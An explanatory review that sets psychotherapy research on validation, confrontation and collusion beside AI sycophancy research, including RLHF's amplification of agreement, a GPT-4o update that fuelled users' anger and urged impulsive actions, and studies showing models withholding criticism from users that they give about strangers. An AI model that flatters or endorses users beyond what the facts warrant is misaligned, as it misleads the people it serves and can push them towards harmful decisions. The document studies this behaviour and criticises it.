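# Validation, Confrontation and User-Adjustable Agreeableness in AI Assistants

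## What validation, confrontation, collusion and sycophancy mean

Validation and confrontation are two ways a helper can respond to what someone feels or believes. Psychotherapy researchers have studied both for decades, along with collusion, in which a therapist goes along with something that keeps the client's problem going. AI assistants such as ChatGPT tend to agree with users more than they should, a related problem that AI researchers call sycophancy. Users can now often choose how warm, blunt or argumentative an assistant is. The two fields sometimes use the same word differently. Psychotherapists use validation as a treatment technique, while some tests of AI assistants count it as a sign of sycophancy.

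Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her sister has not answered her messages for three weeks. She says the silence proves that her sister has contempt for her, and that she is going to cut her sister off.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her sister has been silent for three weeks, that the silence shows contempt, and that she plans to cut her sister off. Her message contains a feeling, an inference and a plan, and a reply can treat each differently. Three weeks of silence from a sister would hurt most people. The silence may not show contempt, since the sister may be ill, ashamed of something or just bad at answering, and cutting her off could be a mistake even if the contempt is real. To validate is to communicate that the woman's feelings or reactions make sense in her situation. To endorse is to agree that her belief is true or that her plan is right. A challenge is any response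 that questions the belief or the plan, from "has she gone quiet like this before?" to "you're wrong about her". One reply can validate the hurt, withhold endorsement of the inference and challenge the plan.

### Validation and its levels

NHS Scotland gives clinicians who treat personality disorder a similar example. A man called Bill expects a friend to phone. When the friend doesn't, Bill decides that the friend no longer likes him and cuts himself to reduce his anger. His therapist tells him that anyone would feel angry and let down if they thought a friend had snubbed them. Then she asks how he knows that the friend did it on purpose, and with a little prompting Bill suggests that the friend may have lost his phone or run out of credit. By saying "if they thought", the therapist acknowledges that Bill's anger makes sense given his belief, without saying whether the belief is true.

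The technical sense of validation owes most to Marsha Linehan, the American psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour that balances acceptance of the client with work on change. Linehan, in *Levels of Validation*, lists six levels. Applied to the silent sister, they might run as follows:

1. Pay attention. The listener takes in what the woman has actually written.
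2. Reflect it back without judgement. "You've written several times and heard nothing."
3. Work out what she has probably left unsaid. "I wonder if you're also afraid that you did something."
4. Show an understanding of the causes. "The last person who went quiet on you never came back, so silence hits you hard."
5. Acknowledge what is valid. "Three weeks is a long time to leave a sister without an answer."
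6. Show equality, by treating her as a competent person who can make the mistakes that anyone makes. "Plenty of people have drafted that furious message."

Linehan also teaches that a therapist should validate only what is valid. The NHS guidance calls even Bill's self-harm valid, but levels four and five explain most of this apparent conflict. Every reaction has causes, so nearly every reaction qualifies for the fourth level. Bill, for example, cut himself because nothing else had ever reduced his anger. The fifth level also requires the reaction to fit the facts as they now stand. The woman's hurt fits them, but her conclusion about contempt does not, or not yet, so a helper who tells her "yes, that's contempt" has moved from validation to endorsement.

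DBT builds this limit into the treatment. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes a skill called "Check the facts" as the counterpart of validation. Patients learn to separate thoughts and emotions from facts, so they can catch themselves thinking, for example, "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong". *The who and what of validation* notes that few researchers have tested how or why validation works, although the leading idea is that it lowers the intensity of an emotion enough for the person to learn.

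### Confrontation, collusion and the relationship around them

Clinicians use "confrontation" to mean challenging a client about their own thoughts, feelings or behaviour. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) adopts an older definition of it as direct, "reality-oriented" feedback. Often the feedback points to a discrepancy. For example, a therapist might remark that on Monday a client described her sister as working double shifts, but today she can think of no reason for her sister's silence. Telling the client that she does this to everyone and enjoys playing the victim would also count as confrontation. The paper applies the term to everything from frank feedback to screamed denunciation, ridicule and deliberate humiliation. The harsher forms took hold in American addiction treatment in the mid-twentieth century. A claim that confrontation helps or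 harms is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of confrontation.

Respectful confrontation depends on having something to compare a person's words with. White and Miller describe counsellors who compare what a client says with what he did, what he said the day before or what his family reported. An assistant usually hears only from the user, so it can notice when she contradicts herself but can't check her account with her family.

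Deliyanidis, Stiefel and colleagues reviewed 80 medical publications on collusion. In *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions* (2024), they write that the term entered psychoanalysis as a description of couples held together by an unconscious bond. By their own definition, two or more people share an unresolved issue without being aware of it, and it locks them into a joint defence against it. Most of the publications they reviewed use the term more simply, for cases such as a doctor and a dying patient who both avoid the prognosis, or a doctor who signs off sick leave that he knows to be unjustified. All these uses involve avoidance, since each spares both people an unpleasant conversation.

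The simpler sense of collusion is more useful for comparison with chatbots because it requires no theory of the helper's unconscious. In this sense, a helper colludes by going along with a belief or habit that maintains the client's problem, even if everything the helper says is true. For example, someone with health anxiety may ask ten times whether a mole is harmless and get ten correct answers, and those answers can still keep them asking.

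How a client takes a challenge depends partly on the therapeutic alliance. *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* gives psychologist Edward Bordin's standard definition of the alliance as the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals of therapy and how to reach them. A client can like her therapist and still have a weak alliance with him if she came to therapy to end a relationship and he is trying to repair it.

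Therapists speak of resistance when a client argues, interrupts, ignores the therapist or denies what he says. The word implies that the client is the problem, which is often unfair. Teaching material from the UNC School of Medicine treats interruptions and self-defence as signs of disharmony between two people, and also lists what the clinician may contribute, such as arguing for change and supplying solutions. Reactance, a person's readiness to oppose whatever feels like pressure or control, may partly explain resistance. The woman may want to cut her sister off even more if she is told not to.

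Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change, tries to avoid provoking that reaction. Miller co-founded it, so White and Miller's verdict on confrontation comes partly from the founder of a rival method. Instead of arguing about the sister, a counsellor working this way might ask the woman what she would miss if the two never spoke again, so that any reason for staying in touch comes from her.

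### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users more than the facts warrant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three kinds, according to whether the model goes along with a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling. A model might accept the woman's wrong date for the last message, agree with her verdict on her sister, or feed her anger. The paper also distinguishes this behaviour from human sycophancy, in which people flatter to get something, because a model's agreement results from its training data and what its developers optimised for rather than from self-interest.

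The phrase "beyond what the facts warrant" is hard to apply in a case like this one, because nobody in the conversation knows why the sister is silent. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 first commented on each post as a story about a stranger, then answered the same text as a message from the user. When a model had found the stranger in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Shifts in the other direction were rare. The prompts may explain some of the gap, since the first asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post. But most of the posts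 ask for a verdict themselves, so giving one to other people and withholding it from the poster would not seem very honest.

Much of the tendency comes from training on approval. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model is trained on their choices to give each reply a score, called its reward, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards high-reward replies while limiting how far it drifts from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if raters lean towards agreement. In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose, for illustration,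 that the untuned model tells the woman she is right 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time, and that agreeing replies score one point higher. The share of agreeing replies rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If correcting replies scored higher, the same procedure would make the model more candid. Tuning also has little effect where the untuned model is already nearly certain to correct the user. In the paper's experiments, differences in reward between agreeing and correcting replies were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

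OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI had changed several things at once and calls the ratings only a likely contributor, so the episode is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. The pre-launch trial is perhaps more informative, because the users who tried the model seemed to like it and OpenAI launched it on that basis, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

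Researchers have not settled how to measure these behaviours. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares two widely used tests. SycEval mainly counts explicit agreement with a user's factual claims. ELEPHANT counts validation, indirect criticism, acceptance of the user's framing, and siding with the user in a moral conflict regardless of which side they take. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. The tests may measure different behaviours, and there is evidence from inside the models that such behaviours are separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found distinct internal patterns for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and excessive praise, and showed that each could be turned up or down independently. Human judges distinguish such behaviours less clearly. In the studies behind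 *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the more sycophantic people found a chatbot, the more empathic they found it.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, describe levels of validation running from critical through neutral, affirmative and sycophantic to "hyper-sycophantic". About 1,000 people rated replies written to fit each level, using six statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." Perceived sycophancy rose along the scale, especially between affirmative and sycophantic, while trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level. But the scale varies agreement and tone together. Its critical replies question the user in a corrective tone, its sycophantic ones side with her in an approving tone, and a reply that disagrees kindly has no obvious place on it. So we can't tell from the ratings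 whether people distrusted the agreement or the approving tone.

### Tone and stance

Those two things are tone, which is how a reply sounds (warm, neutral or blunt), and stance, which is whether it supports, weighs or disputes the user's view. They vary independently. Here are four replies to the woman with the silent sister:

| | Disputes her view | Supports her view |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Three weeks of nothing from your own sister would hurt anybody. I don't think it proves contempt, though, and I'd ask her what's going on before you end things." | "I'm so sorry, that must hurt terribly. You're right, this is contempt, and you deserve better. Cutting her off is the healthy choice." |
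| **Cold** | "Silence doesn't prove contempt. Ask her before you end things." | "Yes, that's contempt. Cut her off." |

The two replies in each column make the same claim about her sister. Both replies in the right-hand column are sycophantic, because a curt reply can go beyond the facts as easily as a gushing one.

The table leaves out the middle of the stance dimension, where a reply sets out reasons on both sides. It also leaves out the reply that consoles her without mentioning contempt or the plan. That reply may be right for someone in tears, but as a habit it is what Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy, in which the model says nothing where it would have criticised a stranger.

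In *Describing therapeutic projects across sequences*, Weiste (2015) analysed 70 recorded therapy sessions and distinguished supportive from unsupportive disagreement. In supportive disagreement, the therapist validates the client's emotional experience while differing from the client's account, whereas in unsupportive disagreement the therapist dismisses the account as unrealistic.

Measures of sycophancy often miss the distinction between a reply's manner and its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told a poster he was in the wrong. The rewrites were meant to be more receptive, which means showing more sign of having considered the poster's side. They kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as more sycophantic on common measures, evidently because of their manner. Receptiveness is not quite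 the same as warmth, since it includes hedging, and enough hedging will blur a verdict. Still, the result shows that an honest reply can score high on sycophancy.

The same experiment illustrates the two effect sizes that recur in this research. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Rewriting raised receptiveness by 1.50 standard deviations, a d of about 1.5, which puts the average rewritten comment above roughly 93% of the originals if the scores follow a bell curve. The second, r, is the strength of an association on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Receptiveness and measured sycophancy were correlated at r = 0.64.

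An agreeableness setting is any control that lets a user change an assistant's tone, its stance or both. A label such as "blunt" doesn't make clear which of these it changes. If the woman asks for brutal honesty, she may get the reply at the lower right, which sounds tough but agrees with everything she wrote.

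## Trials that compared confrontational and supportive therapists

Researchers can test whether confrontation helps by randomly assigning clients to confrontational or supportive therapists. Most of these trials come from addiction treatment in the United States, where harsh confrontation was routine for decades. In the trials in White and Miller's 2007 review, harsh confrontation never clearly worked better than the alternative, and sometimes it did worse. But few of those trials tested respectful challenge, and the benefits of supportive counselling have looked smaller in later reviews than in early ones.

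### Synanon, the hot seat and the theory of denial

In January 1958 Charles Dederich, an alcoholic who had been sober for less than a year, began hosting a weekly discussion group in Ocean Park, California. The meetings were loud and profane. By September he had fallen out with the local Alcoholics Anonymous groups, and he and his followers left to form Synanon, a community in which former addicts ran the treatment themselves. Its main practice was the Game, a leaderless group session in which members attacked and ridiculed one another to break down their defences. Such communities also made some members shave their heads or wear a sign reading "I'm a baby". By the mid-1970s, according to White and Miller, more than 500 American treatment programmes had copied Synanon.

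Hazelden, an influential alcoholism treatment centre, adopted a version of the method in the late 1960s, when it began admitting younger drug users whom its staff found hard to manage. One patient sat in the middle of the group, in the "hot seat", while the others assessed him against a list of 23 items, 22 of which were character defects. At early AA meetings, by contrast, members gave one another no direct feedback and answered a confession with a similar story of their own.

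The theory behind the hot seat came largely from Harry Tiebout, a doctor with close ties to AA. In the 1940s and 1950s he argued that alcoholics had inflated egos and elaborate defences, including denial, which kept them from seeing their condition. He thought they would recover only after a kind of surrender, which a therapist could bring on sooner by breaking down those defences. A counsellor who believes this will struggle to find evidence against it, because they will treat a client's admission of a drinking problem as confirmation and dismiss any disagreement as denial.

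White and Miller also point out that confrontation produces the denial used to justify it. Most people become defensive when someone accuses or demeans them, so a counsellor who confronts every client will keep meeting denial and conclude that these clients need more confrontation. Researchers who looked for a set of defences typical of alcoholics didn't find one. In a 1975 study, patients who showed more denial had better treatment retention and outcomes.

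Hazelden had publicly renounced confrontation by 1985. It remained popular elsewhere, and in a 2001 survey 46% of addiction treatment staff agreed that the field should use more of it.

### Two styles from the same counsellors

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes how William Miller came to the question by accident. He had trained nine counsellors to deliver the same behaviour therapy to problem drinkers, and three supervisors observed them and ranked them on empathy. The rankings predicted how much clients were drinking six months later (r = .82) and two years later (r = .51). At six months, 75% of the least empathic counsellor's clients had not improved, while all the clients of two other counsellors had. Clients were randomly assigned to counsellors, so the empathic counsellors had not picked easier clients. But there were only nine counsellors,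 and the empathic ones may also have been better at other parts of the job.

A later trial had the same counsellors use both styles. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered a two-session check-up to 42 problem drinkers (18 women and 24 men) and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had the check-up immediately with confrontational counselling, another had it immediately with client-centred counselling, and the third went on a waiting list.

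In both kinds of check-up, counsellors gave drinkers feedback on an assessment of their drinking, so the supportive counsellors did not withhold the facts. As Miller and Rose describe it, confrontational counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change, and confronted resistance whenever it came up. This was closer to a determined argument than to the hot seat. Supportive counsellors tried to understand how the client saw things, reflected back what they heard and drew out the client's own worries.

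The check-up seems to have worked. Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later, and people who had the check-up straight away reduced their drinking significantly more than those who had to wait. White and Miller report a 69% reduction with client-centred counselling and 41% with confrontation, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the three groups were equal in size, each style had about 14 clients. A trial that small would need a true difference of about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which would be a very large effect for a change of counselling style. The result is therefore consistent with either a substantial advantage for client-centred counselling or none.

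The effect on the sessions was clearer. Clients who got the listening style voiced about half as much resistance and spoke in favour of changing about twice as much. The style is the most likely cause of the difference, because the researchers assigned it at random and the same people delivered both styles.

The researchers then coded the audiotapes for what each counsellor had actually done, and one behaviour predicted drinking a year later. The more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client drank (r = .65). This correlation accounts for about 42% of the variation in drinking, which is more striking than the non-significant difference between groups. But it is weaker evidence, because the trial randomised only the style a counsellor was supposed to use, and how often he confronted a particular client depended partly on the client. A man who drank heavily and disputed his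 feedback would have given his counsellor more to confront, and he might well have been drinking heavily a year later whoever he had seen. Miller was aware of this problem and titled his comment on another group's study *Confrontation and resistance as chicken and egg* (Miller, 2006).

There is weak evidence that something like this happened. If all the variation in confrontation had come from the assigned style, a correlation of .65 would correspond to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between the two groups' drinking. Even 14 people per group would almost certainly have been enough to detect a gap that wide, but the groups did not differ significantly. Some of the correlation therefore probably arose within each style, where counsellors confronted some clients more than others for their own reasons. The researchers also coded several behaviours, and the strongest of several correlations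 in a small sample tends to be an overestimate.

The same caution applies to resistance. The trial gives good evidence that confrontation provokes resistance, and resistance predicted heavier drinking at 6, 12 and 24 months. But people who argue with a counsellor about their drinking may be the ones who already intend to continue, in which case provoking other clients to argue would not make them drink more.

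### Turning resistance up and down

*Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance* (Patterson and Forgatch, 1985) got around part of the problem of telling whether therapists' behavior causes clients' resistance or the reverse. Patterson's group had already developed a system for coding resistance on videotape. *Observation of client resistance* (Chamberlain, Patterson and colleagues, 1984) used it on 27 families who had sought help managing a child, and found that resistance was related to how likely a family was to complete treatment and to how the therapist rated the outcome.

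In the first of their two studies, Patterson and Forgatch coded what therapists did and how clients reacted. Clients were more likely to be uncooperative just after the therapist had taught or confronted them, and less likely just after the therapist had supported them or helped them to talk. On its own, this result has the same weakness as the correlation in the drinkers' trial, since a therapist may start confronting a client because the client has become difficult.

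So in the second study the therapists changed their behaviour on instruction. The design, known as ABAB, alternates two conditions with the same person. A therapist begins without much teaching or confronting (A), introduces a lot of both (B), withdraws them (A) and brings them back (B). If resistance rises each time the therapist switches to B, the client's personality can't explain it, because the client is the same throughout, and a coincidence would have to happen twice. Miller and Rose describe resistance rising and falling in steps as the therapists moved between directive and reflective styles.

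This is better causal evidence than the correlation with drinking, but it only covers whether clients cooperate in the next few moments, which may matter little to how they are doing a year later. The result for teaching is also a reason not to treat resistance as proof of bad therapy. Behaviour therapists have to teach, and showing a parent how to handle a tantrum is hardly an attack. This is presumably the "paradox for the behavior modifier" in the paper's subtitle. A therapist who agreed with everything would meet very little resistance, but his clients might learn nothing.

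### Prisoners, veterans and families

White and Miller's review covers several trials that measured more important outcomes than tension during a session. In one, Annis and Chan (1983) assigned 100 adult offenders in Canada with drug or alcohol problems to either the usual institutional treatment or an intensive eight-week course of confrontational group therapy. Overall, the confrontational groups did no better. Offenders with low self-esteem did worse after the confrontational therapy and reoffended at higher rates.

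Annis and Chan were testing whether personality changes the effect of treatment, so their result is less likely to be a fluke than most findings confined to one subgroup. An earlier trial is also consistent with it. Annis (1979) placed some of 150 prison inmates in daily two-hour confrontational groups. Over the following year, they did no better than other inmates on employment, drinking, drug use or arrests, and they had significantly lower self-esteem. If confrontation lowers self-esteem, it may well do the most harm to people whose self-esteem is already low.

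Kashner and colleagues (1992) randomly assigned 137 older patients at a veterans' hospital in Dallas to one of two inpatient alcohol programmes. One had empathic staff and tried to build patients' self-esteem, while the other followed the traditional practice of confronting them with past failures and current problems. A year later, the abstinence rate was more than twice as high among patients from the supportive programme. This was the largest advantage for support among these trials with a hard outcome and a reasonable sample. But the trial compared whole programmes, which could have differed in staff quality or morale as well as in how much they confronted patients.

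Families have used confrontation too. In the 1970s Vernon Johnson, an American clergyman, popularised the "intervention", a surprise meeting at which relatives and friends tell a drinker what the drinking has done to them and ask him to get help. In a 1999 trial, Miller, Meyers and Tonigan randomly assigned 130 concerned relatives and friends to prepare for a Johnson intervention, to receive counselling that encouraged them to join Al-Anon (a fellowship for the families of alcoholics), or to learn a behavioural approach. In the behavioural group, 64% got their drinker into treatment, compared with about 21% in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

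The main problem with the Johnson approach was that 70% of the people who prepared for the meeting never held it. The trial is therefore evidence against recommending the intervention to families, but it doesn't show how well the meeting works when it takes place. Earlier reports without control groups suggested that completed interventions were very effective, but the families who went ahead may have been those whose drinker was most likely to agree to treatment.

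Encounter groups were group sessions, popular in the 1960s and 1970s, that promised personal growth through frank talk about feelings. Lieberman, Yalom and Miles (1973) compared several styles of leading them and found few differences in benefit, but aggressive, confrontational leaders had an unusually high number of casualties, meaning participants who came out worse. Encounter groups were not a treatment for addiction, so the danger cannot be limited to people with drink or drug problems.

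Confrontation may also drive clients away. Pomerleau and colleagues (1978) compared a confrontational group for drinkers with a behavioural one, and the dropout rate was four times as high in the confrontational group. Schaefer and colleagues (1971) showed alcoholic patients videotapes of themselves drunk, and 56% left treatment, compared with 10% of a control group.

Some of the confrontations in the review involved no hostility. American courts have often ordered drunk drivers to attend victim impact panels, where people who have lost relatives to drunk driving tell their stories. Woodall and colleagues (2000) persuaded judges to choose at random which offenders would attend. First offenders reoffended at the same rate whether or not they attended, but repeat offenders who attended were more likely to drive drunk again than those who didn't. Offenders generally left the panels feeling guilty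 and ashamed. White and Miller take these results as evidence against the idea that people change if you can make them feel bad enough.

Two other results suggest that unwelcome facts can help when they come without pressure. Heavy drinkers cut down after receiving a letter that compared their drinking with other people's, although they never met a counsellor. In a 2007 Romanian trial, Mihai and colleagues showed patients videotapes of themselves suffering delirium tremens, the confusion and shaking of severe alcohol withdrawal, and explained the symptoms to them. These patients relapsed less than the control group. The result needs repeating, because the lead author both delivered the treatment and collected all the follow-up data, knowing which group each patient had been in. But the contrast with the older videotape trials is suggestive, because earlier therapists had often used the tapes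 to confront patients.

### How far the trials reach

Most of these studies are small and date from before 1995, and nearly all concern addiction. Many of the participants were prisoners, hospital inpatients or convicted drivers who had little say in their treatment. White and Miller see this lack of choice as part of the danger. Synanon's members had joined voluntarily and gave as much abuse as they received, whereas the programmes that copied it often let staff confront clients who could neither answer back nor leave. A user who sets an assistant to "blunt" has asked for bluntness and can switch it off, but we can't tell from these trials whether that makes harshness safe.

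The review also warrants some caution because Miller co-founded a rival method and ran both the 1993 trial and the trial with families. He and White chose which studies to describe and did not pool the results statistically. But their case does not depend on Miller's own studies, because other researchers, several of whom had expected confrontation to help, ran the studies of veterans (Kashner), prisoners (Annis) and encounter groups.

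The greater limit of these trials is the kind of confrontation they tested. White and Miller attribute the failures to an aggressive or authoritarian style, and they want to keep "confronting" as a name for the goal of helping a client face his situation. They report that counsellors who watch demonstrations of motivational interviewing sometimes call it very confrontational. According to *Relatives' Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use*, the wider research on confrontation is mixed. Hostile confrontation from relatives tends to make people rebel, but some drinkers find it supportive when family or friends confront them, especially heavier drinkers and those who expect sobriety to be hard.

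### Validation without pressure to change

Linehan designed DBT to combine pressure for change with acceptance, after trying each on its own. Dimeff and Linehan (2008), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers*, recall that when therapists concentrated on change, many suicidal patients shut down, stormed out or occasionally attacked the therapist. When therapists stopped pushing and encouraged acceptance instead, patients felt that nobody was taking their suffering seriously, and they became furious or hopeless.

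In a 2002 trial, Linehan and her colleagues randomly assigned 23 heroin-dependent people with borderline personality disorder to a year of either DBT or comprehensive validation therapy. Validation therapy kept DBT's main acceptance strategies but left out the direct push for change and added weekly Narcotics Anonymous meetings. Its therapists were warm and supportive, but they followed DBT's rule of validating only behaviour that served the patient's long-term goals. Patients in both groups also took a medication that replaces opiates.

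DBT pushes firmly for change, but it has little in common with the Game. At the first session, the therapist asks the patient to promise to stop using drugs immediately for as long as she is certain she can manage, even if that is only five minutes, and then to renew the promise. The therapist presses her to change her phone number and to tell friends who use drugs that she has stopped. If she relapses, the therapist works out with her what led to it, without blaming her.

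All the patients in validation therapy stayed for the year, compared with 64% of those in DBT, which in a trial this size probably means that four of eleven left. Opiate use fell in both groups, but only the DBT patients maintained the improvement over the last four months of treatment. In the validation group it rose again, according to Psychiatric Times. Both groups had fewer psychiatric problems at the end of treatment and four months later than they had at the start.

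The trial is too small to establish that validation keeps patients in treatment and pressure gets them to change. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* (Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast, 2016) classes the trial's overall result as no significant difference between the treatments, even though the DBT patients received more therapy and the lead researcher had invented DBT. DBT also teaches skills for coping with emotions, so any advantage might come from the skills rather than the pressure. Uneven dropout makes the drug results even harder to compare, because the patients who left DBT may have been the ones doing worst.

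Lundh and colleagues reviewed seven other trials of therapy for borderline personality disorder, and some of them bear on the same question:

- Turner (2000) had the same therapists give 24 patients either client-centred therapy or a modified form of DBT. The DBT patients did better, and there was no sign that their therapists were any less supportive. But only the modified DBT came with a theory of the patients' disorder, and the researcher favoured it.
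- In a trial with 90 patients, a supportive therapy did about as well as DBT and as transference-focused therapy, which puts less emphasis on empathy and validation.
- In a trial with 88 patients, schema therapy beat transference-focused therapy. Schema therapists offered more support and validation, but independent raters also judged them more competent.

Only Turner's trial found a benefit from adding something to supportive therapy, and none of these trials tested the effect of pushing for change on its own. The 2002 result suggests that patients can be happy to stay in a therapy that has stopped helping them. Retention is therefore a poor measure of success for a therapy, and would be for an assistant too.

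### The later record of motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing also tries to combine support with change, but the counsellor leaves the client to make the case for changing. In *Motivational interviewing* (2005), Hettema, Steele and Miller pooled 72 trials and found an average short-term effect of d = 0.77, which would put the average client ahead of about 78% of the comparison group. At follow-ups of up to a year, the effect had shrunk to 0.30, which would put the average client ahead of about 62%.

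The largest trial, Project MATCH, randomly assigned 1,726 people with alcohol problems to four sessions of a treatment based on motivational interviewing or twelve sessions of one of two other treatments. Miller and Rose report similar outcomes in all three groups for up to three years. The shorter treatment therefore achieved similar results in a third of the sessions, but the trial gave no reason to think that clients improve more with this style than with another competent therapy. Miller and Rose also list trials in which motivational interviewing had no detectable effect on problems such as smoking, eating disorders and drug dependence, and multisite trials in which it worked at some clinics but not others.

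The most thorough assessment is *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* (2023), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 93 trials with 22,776 participants. The table gives its pooled effects on drinking and drug use in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and an asterisk marks a result compatible with no effect.

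| Compared with | Straight after treatment | Short-term follow-up | Medium-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | -0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | no trials | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

A moderate benefit over no treatment fades to almost nothing, and there is no detectable benefit over other active treatments at any point. The comparison with assessment and feedback is the most encouraging and among the more reliable. People in those control groups received reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling, so the conversation does seem to add a little benefit beyond that of the information. Cochrane has low confidence in most of the other figures and judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

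The effect of motivational interviewing also fades outside addiction treatment. According to *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*, programmes that include it get people to exercise more, but the effect tends to shrink over the first year, and there is no good evidence that it lasts longer. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* gathers 155 pooled comparisons from earlier reviews, of which only 11 provide even moderate-quality evidence of a benefit, mostly for less than six months. Exceptions include *The effects of motivational interviewing on patients with comorbid substance use*, a trial in a psychiatric emergency unit. The two groups did equally well for a year, and then the control group relapsed while the motivational interviewing group kept more of its improvement.

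These trials don't support hot-seat therapy, because their control groups weren't shouted at. Cochrane describes usual treatment as telling people their screening results, advising them to stop and giving them something to read. That advice is still a challenge, and motivational interviewing did little or no better. A counsellor who plainly advises a drinker to stop may do about as much good as one who spends an hour drawing out the drinker's own reasons.

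## What recordings of therapy sessions show about challenge

Few of those trials tested the kind of challenge thoughtful therapists use every week, such as remarking that two things a client has said don't fit together. Recordings of ordinary therapy contain many examples. Researchers who study them have found that challenge tends to strain the relationship, at least briefly, but can still be associated with better results if the therapist is warm and deals openly with the strain. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the trials are.

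### How coders turn a session into numbers

A coder labels each thing the therapist says in a recording or transcript, using a fixed list of categories such as open question, reflection or challenge. A second coder usually labels some of the same material to check that the two agree. The researchers then count the labels and test whether the counts are associated with other measures, such as the client's next remark, rating of the alliance or symptoms months later.

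The main advantage of recordings is that they capture what therapists did, which can differ a lot from what they think they did. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *How does motivational interviewing work?*, a British commentary on addiction research, describes probation officers in Oregon who left a two-day workshop on motivational interviewing convinced that they had improved, and still thought so four months later. Tapes showed only small gains at the end of the workshop, and even their greater use of specific techniques had worn off by the follow-up.

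Coding recorded sessions can't establish cause, though, because therapists adjust to their clients. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome and the therapeutic alliance*, discuss a study of 24 people with depression whose therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance was weak. The therapists probably became more supportive because they noticed that a session was going badly, so the finding is not good evidence that support damages an alliance.

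The bias could make challenge look more or less helpful than it is. The drinkers' trial raised the possibility that difficult clients provoke more of it, but therapists may also reserve it for clients who can handle it. Simply counting challenges also gives a clumsy one the same weight as a well-timed one.

Kadur and colleagues found only ten studies that met their criteria, with 121 patients in total. The studies used twelve coding systems, none of which appeared in more than one study. Overall, supportive and exploratory statements were associated with improvement in symptoms, while controlling and challenging statements were associated with poor results.

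The review's evidence against challenge is thinner than that summary suggests. It comes mainly from a study of six depressed patients, which grouped challenges with interpretations, therapists' remarks about themselves and comments on the relationship. The evidence against control comes mainly from a comparison of two patients who had the same therapist. In the largest study, of 40 people with post-traumatic stress or adjustment disorders, symptoms fell more when therapists were more directive (r = .17) and when they were more supportive (r = .14). In a study of psychoanalysis, analysts whose patients did well were warmer, and they pointed out defences and offered interpretations more often. Kadur and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say in general which statements help.

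### From the counsellor's words to the client's behaviour

Researchers have coded many sessions of motivational interviewing. They can use this coding to check a causal chain proposed by Miller and Rose, in which training changes how counsellors speak, which changes how clients speak, which changes what clients do afterwards. The key link is "change talk", a client's own arguments for changing. Its opposite is "sustain talk", the client's arguments for carrying on as before.

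*A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (Magill et al., 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants to test the chain. The behaviour clients were trying to change was mostly drinking or drug use. Coders had sorted counsellors' remarks into those that fit the method, such as open questions, and those that break its rules, such as confronting, warning or giving advice without permission.

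| Link tested | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| More remarks that fit the method, more change talk | .55 |
| More remarks that fit the method, more sustain talk | .40 |
| More remarks that break the rules, more sustain talk | .16 |
| More remarks that break the rules, change talk | not significant |
| Higher share of remarks that fit the method, higher share of change talk | .11 |
| Higher share of change talk, less risky behaviour later | .16 |
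| More change talk, later outcome | not significant |
| More sustain talk, worse outcome later | .19 |

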